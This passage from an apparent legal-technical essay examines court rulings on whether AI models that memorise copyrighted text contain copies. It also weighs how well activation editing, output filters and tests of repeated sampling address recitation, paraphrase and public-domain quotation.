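Most of the lawsuits concern training. In 2025, federal judges in California held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training language models on books was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. A judge in Delaware rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool, and Ross appealed.

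In *Kadrey*, Meta won largely because the authors had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. The judge suggested that a flood of competing books written with AI might do enough harm, even if none of them copied a sentence. Editing a model to suppress recitation would not address that harm.

### Courts on whether the model is a copy

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. The case concerned the lyrics of nine songs and involved two models that OpenAI has since replaced, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Simply asking for a song's lyrics or its chorus could produce long, nearly exact passages, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*.

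The court inferred from the output that the models contained the lyrics. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on them, and the recited passages were too long and complex to match by coincidence. The court didn't require GEMA to show which weights held which lines. According to the law blog TechnoLlama, German law already treats compressed files and thumbnails as reproductions, and the court saw no difference in principle between weights and bits on a hard drive.

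OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis. The court accepted that this covered preparing the training data, but not memorisation in the model (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). It also held OpenAI responsible for the recited lyrics, not the users who had asked for them.

According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. If the order stands, an edit that blocked every lyric from the output would meet only the first requirement, because the same weights would still be on the servers.

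The case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), OpenAI says that the ruling misunderstands the technology because its models learn statistical relationships and hold no copies that anyone can call up. That is a fair description of how the weights work, but it doesn't change the fact that a model can produce most of a song on request. Wyczik makes a stronger objection in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, arguing that the court stretched "reproduction" to cover an accidental by-product of training and so undermined the exception that was supposed to allow training.

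The same court ruled the same way in July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, a US company whose system generates music. Suno argued that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. This limit is weak evidence about six famous songs, since models memorise some works far more fully than others. The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard information, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Suno told Music Week that it had built protections into its platform and was considering an appeal.

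The High Court in London had reached a different result on 4 November 2025, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). Its remaining claim was that Stability had dealt in an "infringing copy", namely the model. The judge found that Stable Diffusion had never contained or stored copies of Getty's works, and therefore held that the model was not an infringing copy.

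The two courts disagree less than this suggests. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that Getty never argued that the model contained its pictures. Getty argued that the statute didn't require a copy. So the High Court in London did not have to decide what follows when someone shows that a model can reproduce a particular work, which was the central issue in Munich. When it gave permission to appeal, the High Court called the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model a novel and important point of law. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons.

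US courts haven't yet decided whether a model is a copy of what it has memorised. They have generally rejected a broader claim, that a model is an infringing derivative work merely because the developer trained it on protected material. Lemley and Cooper predict that judges will take a functional approach, and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract. They think this unsatisfying as policy but the likeliest outcome under current law. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, though he had no clients by July 2026.)

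On that approach, suppression could matter to the second question after all, but a court would have to decide whose ability to extract text counts. With the edit switched on, a user of a closed chatbot might extract nothing, while an engineer with the weights could switch the edit off and recover a whole chapter. The edit would therefore help the developer only if the test is what the public can extract, rather than what the weights can produce.

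In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), Lemley says he isn't sure whether a model contains a copy of a book or a set of instructions for making one on request. If judges decide that it contains a copy, plaintiffs could ask them to order the model destroyed.

### How US law treats recited output and safeguards

Recited output is the simplest case for a copyright owner, because the owner can compare it with the original. In 2025, judges in New York refused to dismiss claims from the New York Times and other plaintiffs that replies from OpenAI's models were substantially similar to their works. Those decisions didn't settle whether the replies infringed. A California court had earlier dismissed a much broader claim, in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, that every reply from a model trained on the plaintiffs' books was an infringing derivative work.

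Safeguards against recitation have also influenced court rulings on training. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had retained compressed copies of the authors' books, but still found the training to be fair use. Anthropic used software to filter the model's output, and the authors did not claim that any infringing text had reached users. Alsup compared the filtering to Google Books' limits on how much of a book it displays, and said that infringing replies would have made the case different. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' remaining claims, which concerned pirated copies.

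In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria noted that Meta's Llama models would not produce more than 50 words from the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. That finding covered only those books, and the author of a book Llama has memorised could have brought very different evidence.

The US Copyright Office reached a similar view in a pre-publication report on AI training in May 2025. One of the factors in fair use is how much of a work the defendant copied, and training normally copies all of it. The Office said this factor may weigh less heavily against a developer if the model's ability to output protected material is effectively limited. It also thought that copying the weights could infringe where the model has memorised substantial protected expression. The report doesn't bind judges, but it suggests a safeguard on outputs can help a developer defend the copying done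 in training, while leaving open whether copying the weights infringes.

Neither *Bartz* nor the report was about activation editing. An edit might count as the same sort of safeguard, but a developer would have to show that it works, and a filter on the model's output is easier to inspect.

### What the edit leaves in the model

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) use four terms that show the limits of suppression. Memorisation is a property of the model. Regurgitation is when the model outputs a near-exact copy of training text, whatever the user intended, and extraction is when a user deliberately causes this. Reconstruction is obtaining such a copy from the model by any means, including ones that bypass ordinary text generation.

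An activation edit can make a model recite memorised text less often and make that text harder to extract. It can't stop someone who has the weights from reconstructing the text, because they can run the model without the edit. Removing the text is a stricter goal that requires changing the weights until the model is no better at reproducing it than a model that never trained on it, whatever the extraction method.

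The difference may have little practical effect for a closed model, since only the provider can switch off the edit, but it is decisive for an open model because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the edit out.

A developer can build the simplest edits into the weights before release. Suppose $\hat v$ is a direction of length 1 and $W$ is a matrix that writes to the residual stream. The developer replaces $W$ with

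$$W' = (I - \hat v\hat v^{\top})\,W$$

Since $\hat v^{\top}W' = 0$, the new matrix can't write anything along $\hat v$. Doing this to everything that writes to the residual stream has the same effect as ablating the direction at every layer. Strictly, this edits weights rather than activations, but it still doesn't remove the passage from the model. The other weights that help to produce it are unchanged, and further training could make the model carry the same information along another direction. A gated edit can't be folded into a matrix this way, because it depends on whether a reading passes a threshold.

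Even users who can't touch the weights can keep trying. GEMA's exhibits in the Suno case repeated each identical prompt between 4 and 176 times, according to Conventus Law. If an edit leaves a probability $p$ of recitation on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one recitation in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 176$, the chance of at least one recitation is 83%, so an edit that blocks 99 attempts out of 100 would probably fail against a claimant who tries 176 times. The standard test for memorisation doesn't measure this risk because it uses greedy decoding, which gives the same reply every time. To estimate how an edit would fare in court, a developer would need to sample many replies to each prompt and report how often at least one of them recites the text.

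### Copies with a few words changed

Copyright law doesn't require an exact match. In the OpenAI case, some of the recited lyrics contained invented words, but the Munich court held that the songs were still recognisable.

Suppose a song has 200 words in lines of eight, and an edited model gets one word wrong in every line. No run of correct words is longer than 14, so a test that looks for a run of 50 matching tokens would miss the reply. But 175 of the 200 words are right, and anybody who knew the song would recognise it. Zhang and colleagues' count of near-copies suggests that weak edits can produce this kind of result.

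In the 2009 *Infopaq* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that reproducing just 11 words of a newspaper article may infringe copyright if those words express the author's own intellectual creation. The usual memorisation test uses a threshold of 50 tokens, roughly 35 to 40 English words, so a model could pass it while reciting a passage three times as long as the 11-word extract.

The most detailed recent guidance on paraphrase comes from *Like Company v Google*, a case about retrieval rather than memorisation. A Hungarian publisher complained that the Gemini chatbot had reused its articles, which the chatbot retrieves from the web when a user asks a question. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice before it rules, would ask whether the article's form of expression remains so recognisable that the user no longer needs to read the original (*Opinion of Advocate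 General Szpunar*, 3 November 2026). Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) explains that paraphrasing doesn't necessarily avoid infringement, because language models can now reword an article so easily. Anyone may still report facts and use individual words or very short extracts.

The opinion isn't binding, and it concerns a special right for press publishers. But if courts applied the same test to memorised text, an edit that only made the model's wording less exact would help little.

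A match can also be harmless, since few people would sue over the page menus and trademark notices that Pythia recites. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) describes "substantial conceptual ambiguity" about how memorisation in models relates to copying in law. To inform a legal judgement, an evaluation would need to measure how much protected expression a reader could recognise, which a count of matching tokens does not do by itself.

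### Why a developer might suppress recitation anyway

The main reason to suppress recitation is that it can reduce the number of infringing replies, each of which may be a separate wrong and may also lose the author a sale. This benefit remains even if the courts eventually decide that the model itself was a copy all along.

Suppressing recitation may also help resolve a dispute. Getty says it dropped its claim about Stable Diffusion's output because Stability agreed to block the prompts in question, although Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* casts doubt on whether this was the main reason. Blocking prompts has the same purpose as activation editing, though the method is different, and it meant Getty no longer needed a court order to stop those outputs.

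Szpunar's opinion gives safeguards more weight than any of the rulings outside the United States do. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, he would hold a chatbot's provider responsible if infringement is part of its business model or if it has failed to take credible and effective measures to prevent infringement. Occasional accidents would not be decisive. On the facts he had seen, Google appeared to have suitable safeguards. The Court of Justice follows its advisers in most cases and should rule in the coming months (Landauro and Foo, 2026, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*).

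Elsewhere, taking care to prevent recitation gives a company less legal protection. Suno lost in Munich despite its safeguards. In the United States, a company can infringe copyright without meaning to, but its state of mind affects how much it pays. Statutory damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A serious attempt to prevent recitation would be useful evidence that the infringement wasn't wilful.

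To fit an edit like Gated Subspace Steering, a developer has to find passages that the model has memorised. A list of those passages could show that the developer took care, but it would also show that the developer knew what the model could recite. A claimant might ask for the list, and then ask to test the model with the edit switched off.

### Blocking text that people are entitled to use

Some recitation is lawful and useful. US fair use can cover quotation for criticism, teaching or news reporting, and UK and EU law have their own provisions for quotation. A reviewer may be entitled to quote four lines of a song, while a website that printed the whole song would infringe. Whether copying is lawful depends partly on its purpose and amount, but an activation edit responds only to the model's internal state, so it could block both the review quotation and the full lyrics, or neither.

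Public-domain text creates a bigger problem because it includes some of the text that models memorise most heavily. Many websites reproduce Shakespeare, the King James Bible and the US Constitution, and anyone may copy the original words, although special Crown rights apply to printing the King James Bible in the UK. The signal that Gated Subspace Steering uses to find memorised tokens cannot distinguish *Hamlet* from a novel published last year. A developer could fit the edit only to protected works, but the resulting direction might still represent recitation in general.

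Existing tests sometimes count this damage as success. Suri and colleagues scored edits as successful when they stopped a model from quoting out-of-copyright books, and Huang and colleagues tested unlearning on a Shakespeare sonnet. These are sensible ways to study memorisation, but a company trying to avoid infringement has no reason to suppress out-of-copyright texts. It should test whether the edited model can still quote them accurately.

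An inaccurate quotation may be worse than a refusal, because an edited model usually gives no sign that its wording differs from the original. Losing a phrase such as "if necessary", as in Zhang and colleagues' example, could change someone's obligations under a statute or contract. A matching filter can avoid this by leaving public-domain works out of its index, allowing quotations below a set length, and notifying the user when it withholds text.
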